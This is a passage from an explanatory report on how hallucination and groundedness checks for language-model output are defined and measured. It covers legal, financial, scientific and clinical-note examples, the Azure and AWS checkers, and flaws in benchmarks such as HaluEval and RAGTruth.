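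Giving the checker the cited decision is one way around the gaps. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) does this with its own synthetic benchmark, built from decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. The benchmark tests whether a checker can spot a claim that the provided decision doesn't support. A checker with only that decision still can't detect that a later court overruled it.

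### Finance: the right digits and the wrong figure

Suppose a company's annual report contains the following table, under the heading "in millions of dollars". Accountants put negative numbers in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 480 | 400 |
| Net income | (12) | 30 |

A language model might make any of these claims about it:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $480 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 | Unsupported | Wrong period: the figure covers the whole year |
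| Revenue in 2025 was $480,000 | Unsupported | Wrong unit |
| The company made a profit of $12 million in 2025 | Unsupported | Wrong sign: it made a loss |
| Revenue grew by 20% in 2025 | Supported | 80 divided by 400 |
| Revenue grew by 16.7% in 2025 | Unsupported | 80 divided by 480, the wrong base |

A checker that only matches numbers could pass the first three claims, because all their digits appear in the table. It would reject the 20%, which does not. Finding the inputs isn't enough to distinguish the last two claims, because both use 480 and 400. The checker also has to choose the formula and do the division.

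Finance applies the source-only standard to reported figures and a narrow inference standard to calculated ones. Accountants who apply the same formula to the same figures must get the same answer, but they can disagree about which formula to use. Companies define measures such as "adjusted earnings" in their own ways, so a checker may have every number it needs and still be unable to determine which ones to add.

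*VeriFin* (2026) combines a language model with explicit rules to check numerical claims against company filings. It accepts a claim that is consistent with the filing, rejects one that isn't, and abstains if it can't establish the facts or the formula. The paper compares it with an LLM judge on Qwen3-30B's answers to 600 numerical questions about filings. The judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, so about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones. An analyst would still have to check the answers on which it abstained.

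The models that write the answers were also weak at calculation. *FAITH* (2025), which is unrelated to the medical checker of the same name, generates tests from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies and asks models to find and calculate figures. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites *FAITH* as finding that leading models of the time scored 95.6% on simple lookups and close to zero on calculations with several variables. A checker built on one of those models would have had the same weakness, which is a good reason to leave the arithmetic to ordinary code.

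Other benchmarks test whether a detector can compare an answer with a filing. The best known is probably PHANTOM, which Kaur and colleagues published in 2025. According to *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), PHANTOM's builders took passages of roughly 500 tokens (a few hundred words) from four types of US filing: annual reports, notices of major events, fund summaries and documents for shareholder votes. They then wrote a question and an answer for each passage. Detectors did worse when they had to search longer texts, which is a practical problem because an annual report can run to hundreds of pages.

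Of the errors in PHANTOM, 81.3% misrepresent the text. *Beyond Binary Detection* notes that PHANTOM has few errors of other kinds, such as one company's name in place of another's. A detector could therefore score well on it and still be poor at noticing when a correct figure belongs to a competitor. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for Korean financial chatbots, uses five types of error. Four are failures to follow sufficient evidence, and the fifth is inventing an answer when the evidence can't provide one. The benchmark also covers conversations with several turns, in which a chatbot can lose track of what "it" or "that fund" refers to.

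### Science reporting: from one sample to everyone

A summary of a financial text can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a 12% rise in one quarter in the use of digital advice tools among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region. If a summary omits the clients, the region and the quarter, the rise seems to apply to the whole business. Such omissions matter even more in science reporting, because most studies examine a limited sample.

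Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give an example from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original conclusion was that either of two once-weekly doses was better than a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, changes the past tense to the present, and adds a claim about safety that the original conclusion didn't make.

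A general checker might pass the summary because the drug, the patients and the direction of the effect all match the trial. Science reporting relies on the source-only standard, but applies it to a claim's scope as well as its content. Even if later trials proved the drug safe, the summary would still misreport this trial.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts: 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. They looked for three signs of a broader conclusion:

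- a statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks", where the original gave a number or a specific group;
- the present tense where the original used the past;
- a recommendation where the original only described a result.

Conclusions of these kinds appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, an excess of 45 percentage points. Across different prompts, the excess ranged from 26 to 73 points for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, and from −1 to 20 points for the Claude models. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies usually increased the excess. DeepSeek's rose from 26 to 67 points, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4.

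To compare the models with people, the researchers used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one, so the difference in likelihood is smaller. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, 83% of the models' summaries would have.

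The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeated the figure and overgeneralised it to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek across all 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts covered only the 600 summaries of full articles and did not include Llama.

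Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be justified and useful to the public, and they didn't assess whether the evidence warranted them. But they reply that someone who asks only for a summary should get one that keeps the original's scope.

That reply works for dulaglutide but less well for some of their other examples. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek's summary used "is associated", but kept the comparison and the patient group and attributed the conclusion to the study. The change of tense would mislead few readers. The count gives both cases equal weight, so it overstates how often a summary would mislead someone, though it may be a fair measure of how often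 models depart from the original wording.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and two language models differed in how they interpreted unquantified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The researchers suggest that models may write overly broad summaries because they read such statements more broadly than the scientists meant them. An LLM judge that also reads them too broadly could miss the error.

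### Newer models and many sources at once

Tests from late 2026 suggest that the problem persists in newer models. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studied reports that draw on many documents. Such a report can cite a paper that supports its conclusion and ignore another paper in its citation list that limits that conclusion. A checker that looks at one citation at a time would miss this omission.

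The method extracts a report's main conclusions and has two agents search all the documents the report cites, one for support and the other for exceptions, limits and contrary results. A judge then compares each conclusion with the evidence, topic by topic, and scores it from 1 (no overstatement) to 5, where 3 or more means the claim is materially misleading. Across the four sets of questions, 25% to 27% of claims by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, as did 45% to 54% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. The middle scores may include harmless simplifications, because an agent told to find exceptions will usually find some. Severe scores of 4 or 5 were much rarer for Sol (at most 3%) than for Gemini (22% to 35%).

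Models can often recognise this fault when checking is a separate task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, which tended to exaggerate what related papers had established. Building the answers from the model's own judgement and separate checks of the cited papers raised that figure to 95%. For this fault at least, the model already had most of the information a checker needs.

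### The three fields compared

| | Law | Finance | Science reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may serve as evidence | The cited decision, and later decisions that affect it | The filing for the right company and period | The study, including its limits |
| Which inferences are allowed | Applying a ruling to new facts, if the writer presents this as argument | Arithmetic with an agreed formula | Shortening and rephrasing, without a wider conclusion |
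| Which small changes of wording matter | Any word inside a quotation, a page number, "held" for "argued" | "Quarter" for "year", "thousand" for "million", a lost bracket | "Is" for "was", a lost dose, group or time limit |

Changing a claim from past to present tense can be harmless in law but misleading in science and finance. If a court "held" something in 1990, a lawyer may state it as current law, provided that no later court or statute has changed it. In science reporting, the same change can turn one trial's result into a general truth. In finance, "revenue is $480 million" becomes misleading once the company reports another year. A checker that ignores tense would miss the errors in science and finance, while one that flags every change of tense would reject ordinary legal writing.

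## How much the chosen standard changes the measured error rate

The five claims in the ulcer patient's note scored 60% under the source-only standard and 80% under the inference standard. Published error rates can differ for the same reason. If one company finds errors in 10% of its notes and another finds them in 30%, the second company may have worse software or a stricter reviewer, and a hospital choosing between them needs to know which.

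Vachhani and colleagues' drop from 35.2% to 9.1% doesn't isolate the effect of the standard, because their two judges also differed in other ways. Fox and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *One note in three*. They counted the errors in notes by three commercial AI scribes, then had a model review a sample of the same suspected errors again under a different instruction.

### Counting errors in 565 notes

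The three scribes, which the paper calls A, B and C, worked from the same 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Scribe A produced each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes (one consultation is missing for two of the products). The count took four steps:

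1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for a particular kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 suspected errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each one, and the 5,898 that it rated medium or high went forward.
3. Two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, read each suspected error beside the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defend doing so.
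4. An error counted if both reviewers upheld it. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

The two reviewers both upheld 423 suspected errors. They disagreed on another 812, of which GPT-5.4 upheld 195. These 618 findings came from 177 notes (31.3% of the total). The share of notes is a safer measure than the number of findings, because several searches could report the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors, but a second way of grouping them gives between 352 and 529.

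The rate also depended heavily on which consultations were used. It was 43.4% for notes from the British recordings, but 13.5% for notes from ten consultations written by someone who didn't know that the researchers had planted traps in other consultations. Some errors were invented identities and dates, which the scribes might have avoided if they had been given a patient record. Excluding these errors lowers the overall rate to 24.8%.

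These figures don't include any errors that all twelve searches missed. They also don't include any real errors among the 7,780 that Claude Opus 5 discarded as unimportant, because nobody checked those.

### What two clinicians could confirm

Fox, a physician who had designed the review process, judged 30 suspected errors without knowing the panel's verdicts. The panel had upheld 21 of them and rejected the other nine despite rating them important. He accepted 20 of the 21 upheld errors and all nine rejected ones as genuine. A clinician with no other part in the study then judged 16 different items, 12 that the panel had upheld and four that it had rejected, and accepted all of them.

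The two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, which is some evidence that the 618 findings contain few false alarms. But none of the 46 was a false alarm planted to test them, and someone who agreed with every suggestion would have produced almost the same result, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge. The clinicians also saw different items, so the study doesn't measure how often they would agree with each other. And because they judged only errors that a model had suggested, their answers can't show how many errors the searches missed.

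The panel rejected 1,697 suspected errors that it rated important. The clinicians reviewed 13 of these and considered all of them genuine. This is a small sample, and the four that the independent clinician reviewed came from only three consultations. But if clinicians accepted all 1,697, the number of findings would nearly quadruple.

### The same suspected errors under another instruction

For the controlled test, Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 suspected errors. Claude Opus 5 reviewed them again with the same evidence and settings, but with a lenient instruction instead of the strict one.

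Under the strict instruction, the reviewer had to reject any suspected error it was uncertain about. The instruction also listed things that don't count as errors, including paraphrases, standard abbreviations, justified clinical inferences and anything clinically immaterial. Under the lenient instruction, the reviewer had to act like someone reading the note informally before signing it, and uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

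The researchers had also saved each reviewer's separate verdicts from the original count, so they could compare four results on the same notes.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error | Findings per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.00 |
| Full panel | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.17 |
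| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.90 |

A "strict" reviewer here needs a strong case before calling something an error, which gives the note the benefit of the doubt and lowers the error rate. A source-only checker is strict in the opposite sense, because it demands support from the source, and this raises the error rate. In the ulcer patient's note, Vachhani and colleagues' literal judge flagged "Peptic ulcer disease". The strict reviewer might well excuse it as a justified inference, but the lenient reviewer would probably uphold the complaint, because a careful doctor would want to add "suspected".

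The lenient review upheld every suspected error that the panel had upheld, plus 889 more. The two instructions therefore set different cut-offs but did not produce conflicting sets of errors.

The large jump from 9.3% to 79.0% combines the effects of two changes. The strict instruction required more certainty and also excluded whole classes of error, and the test can't show which had more effect. Both instructions are fairly extreme, so two ordinary reviewers would probably differ by less. The 79.0% also doesn't confirm that the notes were bad, because the model that upheld these errors had earlier proposed them and rated them important.

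Changing the reviewing model had a smaller effect on the share of errors upheld, but it still nearly doubled the share of notes with an error, from 27.8% with Claude Opus 5 to 54.8% with GPT-5.5, using the same instruction and the same scribes. Fox and colleagues ran the panel only once, so they don't know how much the figures would change if the same models repeated the review.

### Different errors and a different ranking

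The lenient instruction raised some counts more than others, which makes it harder for a hospital to compare products even if one reviewer judges them all. The panel upheld only 4.3% of complaints that a fact was under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Most doctors would want to move a misplaced fact, even though it is still in the note.

The choice of standard also changed how the products compared. The panel upheld a share of suspected errors about four and a half times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the ratio was only about 1.2. Scribe A had the lowest share both times, but Scribes B and C swapped places. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because of these changes and partly because Scribe A received transcripts while the other two received audio.

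The standard may also explain why studies disagree about which errors are most common. In the earlier studies that Fox and colleagues compare, where people reviewed the notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. In their own count, omissions made up 23.1%, though their searches proposed more omissions than any other specific kind of error. The panel upheld 6.1% of the suspected omissions and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications. A reviewer can settle a suspected fabrication by searching the transcript, but has to judge whether an omitted fact belonged in the note.

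GPT-5.5, one of the panel's two reviewers, later re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions to classify the reasons for rejection. In ten cases, the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Suppose a note mentions a penicillin allergy only in a paragraph about the patient's childhood, and a doctor who looks under "Allergies" finds nothing and prescribes penicillin. Under the panel's rule, this is not an omission, but it would be under a rule that requires the allergy to appear under its own heading.

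### Examinations that never took place

Some entries are serious errors under any reasonable standard. Ten of the consultations were remote, and the transcripts show that no physical examination took place, but Scribes B and C still wrote up examination findings. In one telephone call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note for that call includes a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash.

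Under the source-only standard, the entry is unsupported because the transcript records no examination. It is also unsupported under the inference standard, because a clinician could infer from the patient's description what the rash probably looked like, but not that the doctor had seen it. Medical literature can't show what happened during a particular telephone call either. A later doctor who trusts the note may believe that a colleague has already inspected the rash.

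A checker that compared only the medical content could still miss the error, because the patient did describe a rash. It also has to check who observed what. In another consultation, the patient had taken their own temperature at home. Scribe C entered it among the measurements from the visit, as 13.7°C instead of 37°C, so correcting the number would still leave the reading attributed to the wrong source.

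The panel upheld 42 findings of this kind, which represent about 13 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues give no rate because they don't know how many of the other consultations were remote. Reviewers who agree on the principle can also disagree about the facts. The panel rejected one complaint about skin findings because it thought the consultation had involved more than taking a history, but the independent clinician judged the same entry an error.

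### When reviewers find hallucinations in doctors' notes

Applying a standard to notes written by people can help show how demanding it is. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from Suki's AI scribe with physicians' notes for 97 real consultations in five specialties. Two clinicians rated each note without knowing whether the AI or a physician had written it. They marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

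The physicians hadn't met the patients and had worked from the same recordings and transcripts as the software, so private knowledge of the patient can't explain their 20%. Some of those notes may have contained real mistakes, and others may have contained inferences that the reviewers didn't accept. The ratings can't be used to tell these apart, because each whole note was marked only "Present" or "Absent" for hallucination, so one doubtful inference counted the same as five invented drugs.

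The gap of 11 percentage points is therefore a better measure of the software than the 31% figure, because the same reviewers applied the same form to both sets of notes. However, the comparison involves very few physicians, since only one wrote the comparison notes in each specialty. The reviewers also preferred the AI notes overall, by 47% to 39%, so a clinician can prefer a note that contains more hallucinations. All of the paper's authors had ties to Suki.

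Palm and colleagues reported very high agreement between reviewers about hallucinations (0.94, where 1 is perfect). Suki later reached a different conclusion in *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, which tested the same rating tool on 84 pairs of notes and found that reviewers could not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Their consistency also varied with the model that wrote the note, and a data-formatting bug had at first hidden the worst of the disagreement. If these findings hold, a hospital can't assume that two groups of clinicians will mean the same thing by "hallucination", even when they use the same form.

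Software and people can also produce very different counts from the same notes. Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all worked for the scribe company they evaluated. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, and clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed errors, the software may have flagged harmless wording, or both may have happened.

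In Fox and colleagues' own study, clinicians who were shown a suspected error almost always agreed that it was one. The two studies suggest that clinicians miss most errors when they read unaided but usually accept those that someone points out. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies used different notes and reviewers, but it means that "checked by clinicians" doesn't define a standard unless the study reports what the clinicians saw and what they were asked to decide.

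### A rate without a published rule

The same uncertainty affects tools that summarise patient records. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August preprint in which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated one such tool, Epic IP Insights, across a seven-hospital health system. An automated detector split 671 of the tool's summaries into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinations.

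Yesil Science describes nearly one in eight facts (11.79%) as "fabricated", but doesn't give the detector's rule for what counts as a hallucination, so the figure could include reasonable inferences as well as inventions. The rate also depends on which notes the detector used as evidence, because the tool had used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's notes. Suppose a note the tool used lists a drug, and a later note it didn't use records that the doctor stopped it. A claim that the patient takes the drug is supported by the notes the tool used but contradicted by the full record.

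The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims from five summaries and disagreed on nine. If hallucinations were as common in those five summaries as in the rest, about 35 of the 295 claims would be hallucinations, and a detector that flagged nothing would agree with the physicians 88% of the time. The nine disagreements could therefore be missed hallucinations, up to a quarter of the total, or false alarms.

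When the tool generated a summary a second time, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Some of the variation in a measured error rate therefore comes from the tool itself, even when the standard stays the same.

### Choosing a standard for a purpose

Fox and colleagues don't consider any standard more authoritative than the others, so they want anyone who publishes an error rate to publish the full review method with it. They have released their own instructions, model settings and verdicts. Their company, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI and may benefit if hospitals start to ask for such methods, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

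NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but according to Fox and colleagues it doesn't set a standard for measuring them. Suppliers can therefore choose a standard that favours their product. One company reported that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counted missing information as a defect only if the gap was major or critical. Researchers also have trouble comparing such figures. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, didn't combine their results, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

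A standard that accepts an invented examination is wrong for any medical use. Among standards that reject it, the best choice depends on how the flagged findings will be used. At the rates in the controlled test, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would have about 178 findings to read from the lenient reviewer and about 23 from the panel. Nobody could deal properly with 178 during a clinic, so the strict instruction is more useful there, even though it misses more errors. A team that audits a sample of notes before buying a scribe has more time and might prefer the longer list. A hospital that wants to know whether a software update made its notes worse mainly needs to keep the instruction and the reviewing model unchanged.

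These preferences rest on guesses about which errors matter. To test the guesses, researchers would need to judge every claim in the same set of notes under several written standards, then track outcomes such as whether the signing doctor changed the claim, whether a later clinician corrected it and whether it contributed to a wrong treatment. If doctors almost never corrected the claims that only the source-only standard flags, and those claims led to no harm, the extra flags would be a waste of time. If doctors corrected them as often as other flagged claims, the inference standard would be missing real errors.

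Doctors' edits are an imperfect measure of error, because doctors may miss errors when they sign and some of their changes will be matters of style. Serious harm is also hard to measure, because it is much rarer than error. Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reported hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. Across the summaries by GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, however, the average error scored 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and three errors reached level 4 (the potential for permanent harm) or higher. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of their findings as critical, but their process had already removed most of the minor errors. Their two clinicians also disagreed with some of the grades, with Fox rating errors as more serious and the independent clinician rating them as less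 serious.

A study that measured actual harm to patients would need far more than 565 notes. As a smaller first step, Fox and colleagues propose giving doctors the notes at a normal working pace and seeing which of the known errors they catch before signing.

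## Whether question answering and summarisation need different settings

In some commercial checkers, the customer specifies which task the language model is doing. The usual choices are question answering and summarisation, which differ in ways that affect how a checker should work.

An answer may mean nothing without its question. Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot which drug gave the ulcer patient a rash, and it replies "Penicillin". The checker has to combine that word with the question to get a claim it can judge. A single line of the transcript is then enough to support the claim. If the doctor had asked which drug the patient takes for his blood pressure, the same reply would be wrong.

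A summary usually doesn't answer a specific question, so any part of the source may be relevant to checking it. For example, a summary of a medical visit might say "The patient takes ibuprofen almost every day." This matches what the patient told the doctor, but the doctor then stopped the drug. A checker that reads only the patient's description will pass the summary, which could mislead the next doctor. A summary can also mislead by leaving something out, such as a penicillin allergy.

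A checker needs the question to assess an answer and the whole source to assess a summary, but this doesn't show that the two tasks need different thresholds or standards of support.

### Microsoft's field and task settings

Microsoft sells a checker called groundedness detection as part of Azure AI Content Safety, a service that companies connect to their own software. The customer sends a text and its sources, and the service reports whether any of the text is "ungrounded", meaning the sources don't support it. The customer can also choose a field (Medical or Generic) and a task (QnA, meaning question answering, or Summarization), according to Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*.

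The field and task settings are both optional. Microsoft's technical reference, *Text Groundedness Detection Operations*, lists the defaults as Generic and Summarization. The user's question is also optional unless the task is QnA. If a developer connects the service to a medical chatbot without changing the settings, the service will treat every reply as a general summary, and it may receive a reply such as "Penicillin" without the question.

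The question field is the only concrete difference between the two tasks in the documentation. Microsoft otherwise says only that the field setting tunes the detector's "sensitivity and correction behavior" to the field's terminology and patterns, and that the task setting does much the same for the task. (Correction is an optional feature that rewrites ungrounded text to match the source.) The documentation doesn't cover whether Medical flags more or fewer claims than Generic, how large the difference is, or what tests led to it. The medical setting could plausibly be stricter, which might catch more invented symptoms, or more lenient, which might let it accept "postprandial pain" for pain after meals.

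Microsoft's examples don't clear this up. In the medical one, the source gives the patient's name as Jane and the summary gives it as Kevin. A wrong name would fail in any field, including customer service. Another example dates the Battle of Hastings to 1065 instead of 1066. A text whose verdict changes with the setting would be more useful, and "Peptic ulcer disease" might be one.

The question-answering example shows, perhaps by accident, why the question matters. A user asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5%, and the source gives 4.5% as of July 2024. The service corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%". But the source supports that as the current rate only if the user asked around July 2024, so a better correction would have kept the date.

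The technical reference lists no threshold that customers can set. The service returns a figure for how much of the text is ungrounded, but the reference defines it inconsistently, both as the ungrounded proportion and as a scale on which 1 means entirely grounded. A customer who wants fewer false alarms therefore has little to adjust except the two labels.

### Amazon's adjustable thresholds

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a similar checker that has no task setting but lets customers choose the thresholds. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* lists summarisation, paraphrasing and question answering as supported uses, and the checker requires a query for all three.

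The check scores each response separately for grounding (support from the source) and relevance to the query. If a user asks for the capital of Japan and the model replies that London is the capital of the UK, the reply can be grounded but irrelevant. The customer sets a minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99, and can have the check block any response that scores below either minimum.

For a summary, the query is presumably some version of "summarise this", so the relevance score has little to measure. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers several tasks, similarly puts summaries in a question format by adding a stock request to summarise the document in one sentence. The same input format can therefore serve both tasks, though they may still need different thresholds.

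AWS also offers two tiers with different standards for support. The Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. The Standard tier allows for reasoning and conversational replies, and AWS suggests starting there with a threshold of 0.7. AWS gives no error rates for that threshold, but it tells customers who switch tiers to test their thresholds on their own data. The product also limits responses to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, which affects summaries more than answers.

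### Taking the source away

A checker that compares a text with its source should do much worse when the source is missing. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, tested this on HaluEval, a benchmark with 10,000 examples each of answers, summaries and dialogue. They trained an entailment classifier on 21,000 of the examples, then removed the sources from the test examples and ran it again.

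| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Answers | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Half of HaluEval's responses are hallucinations, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Without the source, the classifier was only slightly better than that on summaries, but it hardly needed the source for answers. (The 0.96 for summaries is probably a little too high. The paper also reports 94% accuracy on them, which allows an F1 of at most 0.94 when half the examples are faulty.)

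Chundru and Biswas suggest that invented answers often contain implausible names or numbers, which the classifier can spot from the question alone. That can't be true of all question answering, because a chatbot may give a wrong but plausible dose of a real drug, and the error can be found only by checking a source.

A better explanation is that people wrote HaluEval's correct answers and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the correct answers are 11.6 tokens shorter on average, and that the shortest candidate is the correct one 95.9% of the time. A classifier given only the words in an answer, without their order, the question or the source, reached an AUROC of 0.966. Chundru and Biswas's classifier could have learned the same cues in training and detected ChatGPT's style instead of a conflict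 with the source.

Other researchers have found similar flaws. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length alone often matched more sophisticated detectors, and that HaluEval's hallucinations also tend to be longer. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) used only the similarity in wording between wrong answers and reference answers, and reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions and 0.71 on a medical one. Their method needs the reference answer, which a working detector wouldn't have, so their result is weaker evidence than that from the word-based classifier. *Beyond Binary Detection* reports that wrong answers in the financial benchmark PHANTOM average 76.5 words and correct ones 35.0.

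The result for answers is therefore mostly evidence about HaluEval. The result for summaries is more believable, but it shows only that a checker needs the source to judge a summary, which few people would dispute.

### Sources too long for the checker

In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) found a much larger gap between the tasks. They used HaluEval to test five detectors small enough to run on a laptop: three measures of how closely a response resembles its source, an entailment classifier, and a combination of the classifier with one of the measures. The best AUROC was 0.873 on answers and 0.749 on dialogue. On summaries, all five scored between 0.469 and 0.574, which is close to guessing.

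Much of that failure came from the setup. The classifier received only the first 800 characters of each source, about a quarter of the median length of 3,458 characters for summary sources. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised its AUROC on summaries from 0.567 to 0.629. With a limit of 3,200 characters, the AUROC fell to 0.577 because many inputs exceeded the model's configured maximum length.

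Cutting the source into 800-character pieces worked better, raising AUROC to 0.683, though the classifier had to run about twenty times as often. The researchers scored every sentence of the summary against every piece, kept each sentence's best score and averaged the results. The method suits claims that rest on one passage. It could still accept "The patient takes ibuprofen almost every day" as supported, because one piece of the transcript supports the claim even though the doctor stops the drug in another.

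The score of 0.873 on answers probably overstates how well these detectors work. The three resemblance measures treated more overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination, and one of them reached 0.817 on answers that way. This works on HaluEval because its invented answers are long and stay on topic, so they share more words with the source than a correct answer of one or two words does. In ordinary use, the same rule would flag answers that quote the source accurately. The classifier, by contrast, raised false alarms on correct answers as short as "two", because they contained too little text to match.

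Faujdar and Kadvani fitted a separate threshold and separate detector weights for each task. In their combined detector, the classifier received 40% of the weight for question answering, 90% for dialogue and 30% for summarisation. These differences seem to support separate settings, but they could reflect quirks of HaluEval as much as differences between the tasks.

### Errors that models made on their own

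RAGTruth is a better test because its errors occurred naturally in responses from six language models. People marked the parts of each response that the source didn't support. The test set has 900 responses each for question answering, summarisation and data-to-text (turning structured records into prose).

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a second language model read the source, the question and the response. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on that model's internal activations to detect unsupported responses. The ranges below cover four reading models. The last column shows how well response length alone predicts hallucination.

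| Task | AUROC of the probes | AUROC of length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.858–0.870 | 0.712 |
| Data-to-text | 0.861–0.880 | 0.482 |
| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 | 0.515 |

All four probes did worst on summaries. Truncation can't be the reason, because even the longest test input fitted easily within the limit. Length probably isn't the reason either. It helps detectors somewhat on answers and not on summaries, but it also doesn't help on data-to-text, where the probes did about as well as on answers. LettuceDetect, a different kind of detector that marks unsupported words, also did worst on summaries, with an AUROC of 0.746 against 0.855 on answers.

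Stronger models may narrow the gap between question answering and summarisation. With the largest reading model, Qwen2.5 14B, the probe scored 0.858 on answers and 0.838 on summaries, a difference of 0.02.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on RAGTruth conflict with these. They tested 22 detection methods, many of which also read a model's activations, and all scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Training set size may explain part of the conflict, since they trained on 400 of their 500 responses, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090. A probe that reads tens of thousands of numbers per response can memorise 400 examples without learning anything general. But some of the 22 methods need no labelled examples, so training set size can't explain why those failed.

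Rathmayr and colleagues also applied their probes to HaluEval without retraining them. The probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on answers but 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The summary scores were 0.10 to 0.17 lower than those on RAGTruth's summaries. A product's "Summarization" setting could have the same problem if its developers tuned it on one kind of summary and a customer used it on another.

### Four medical tasks

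In medicine, whether the model has a source to work from may matter more than whether the task is question answering or summarisation. In *FActBench*, Afzal, Vladika and Matthes (2025) had six language models summarise research papers, summarise papers for lay readers, answer questions from supplied passages, and answer questions from memory. They split the outputs into claims, which an LLM judge and an entailment classifier checked against the source and then, if a claim failed, against Wikipedia. A stricter method accepted a claim only when both checkers did. The baseline was the original FActScore procedure with Wikipedia as its only evidence.

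Eight people with medical backgrounds then scored 20 outputs from each task for factual correctness, on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Task | Wikipedia only | LLM judge | Classifier | Both must accept | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 54.8 | 96.9 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Lay summaries | 52.5 | 97.6 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| Answers from passages | 38.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 87.3 |
| Answers from memory | 71.3 | 88.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 62.7 |

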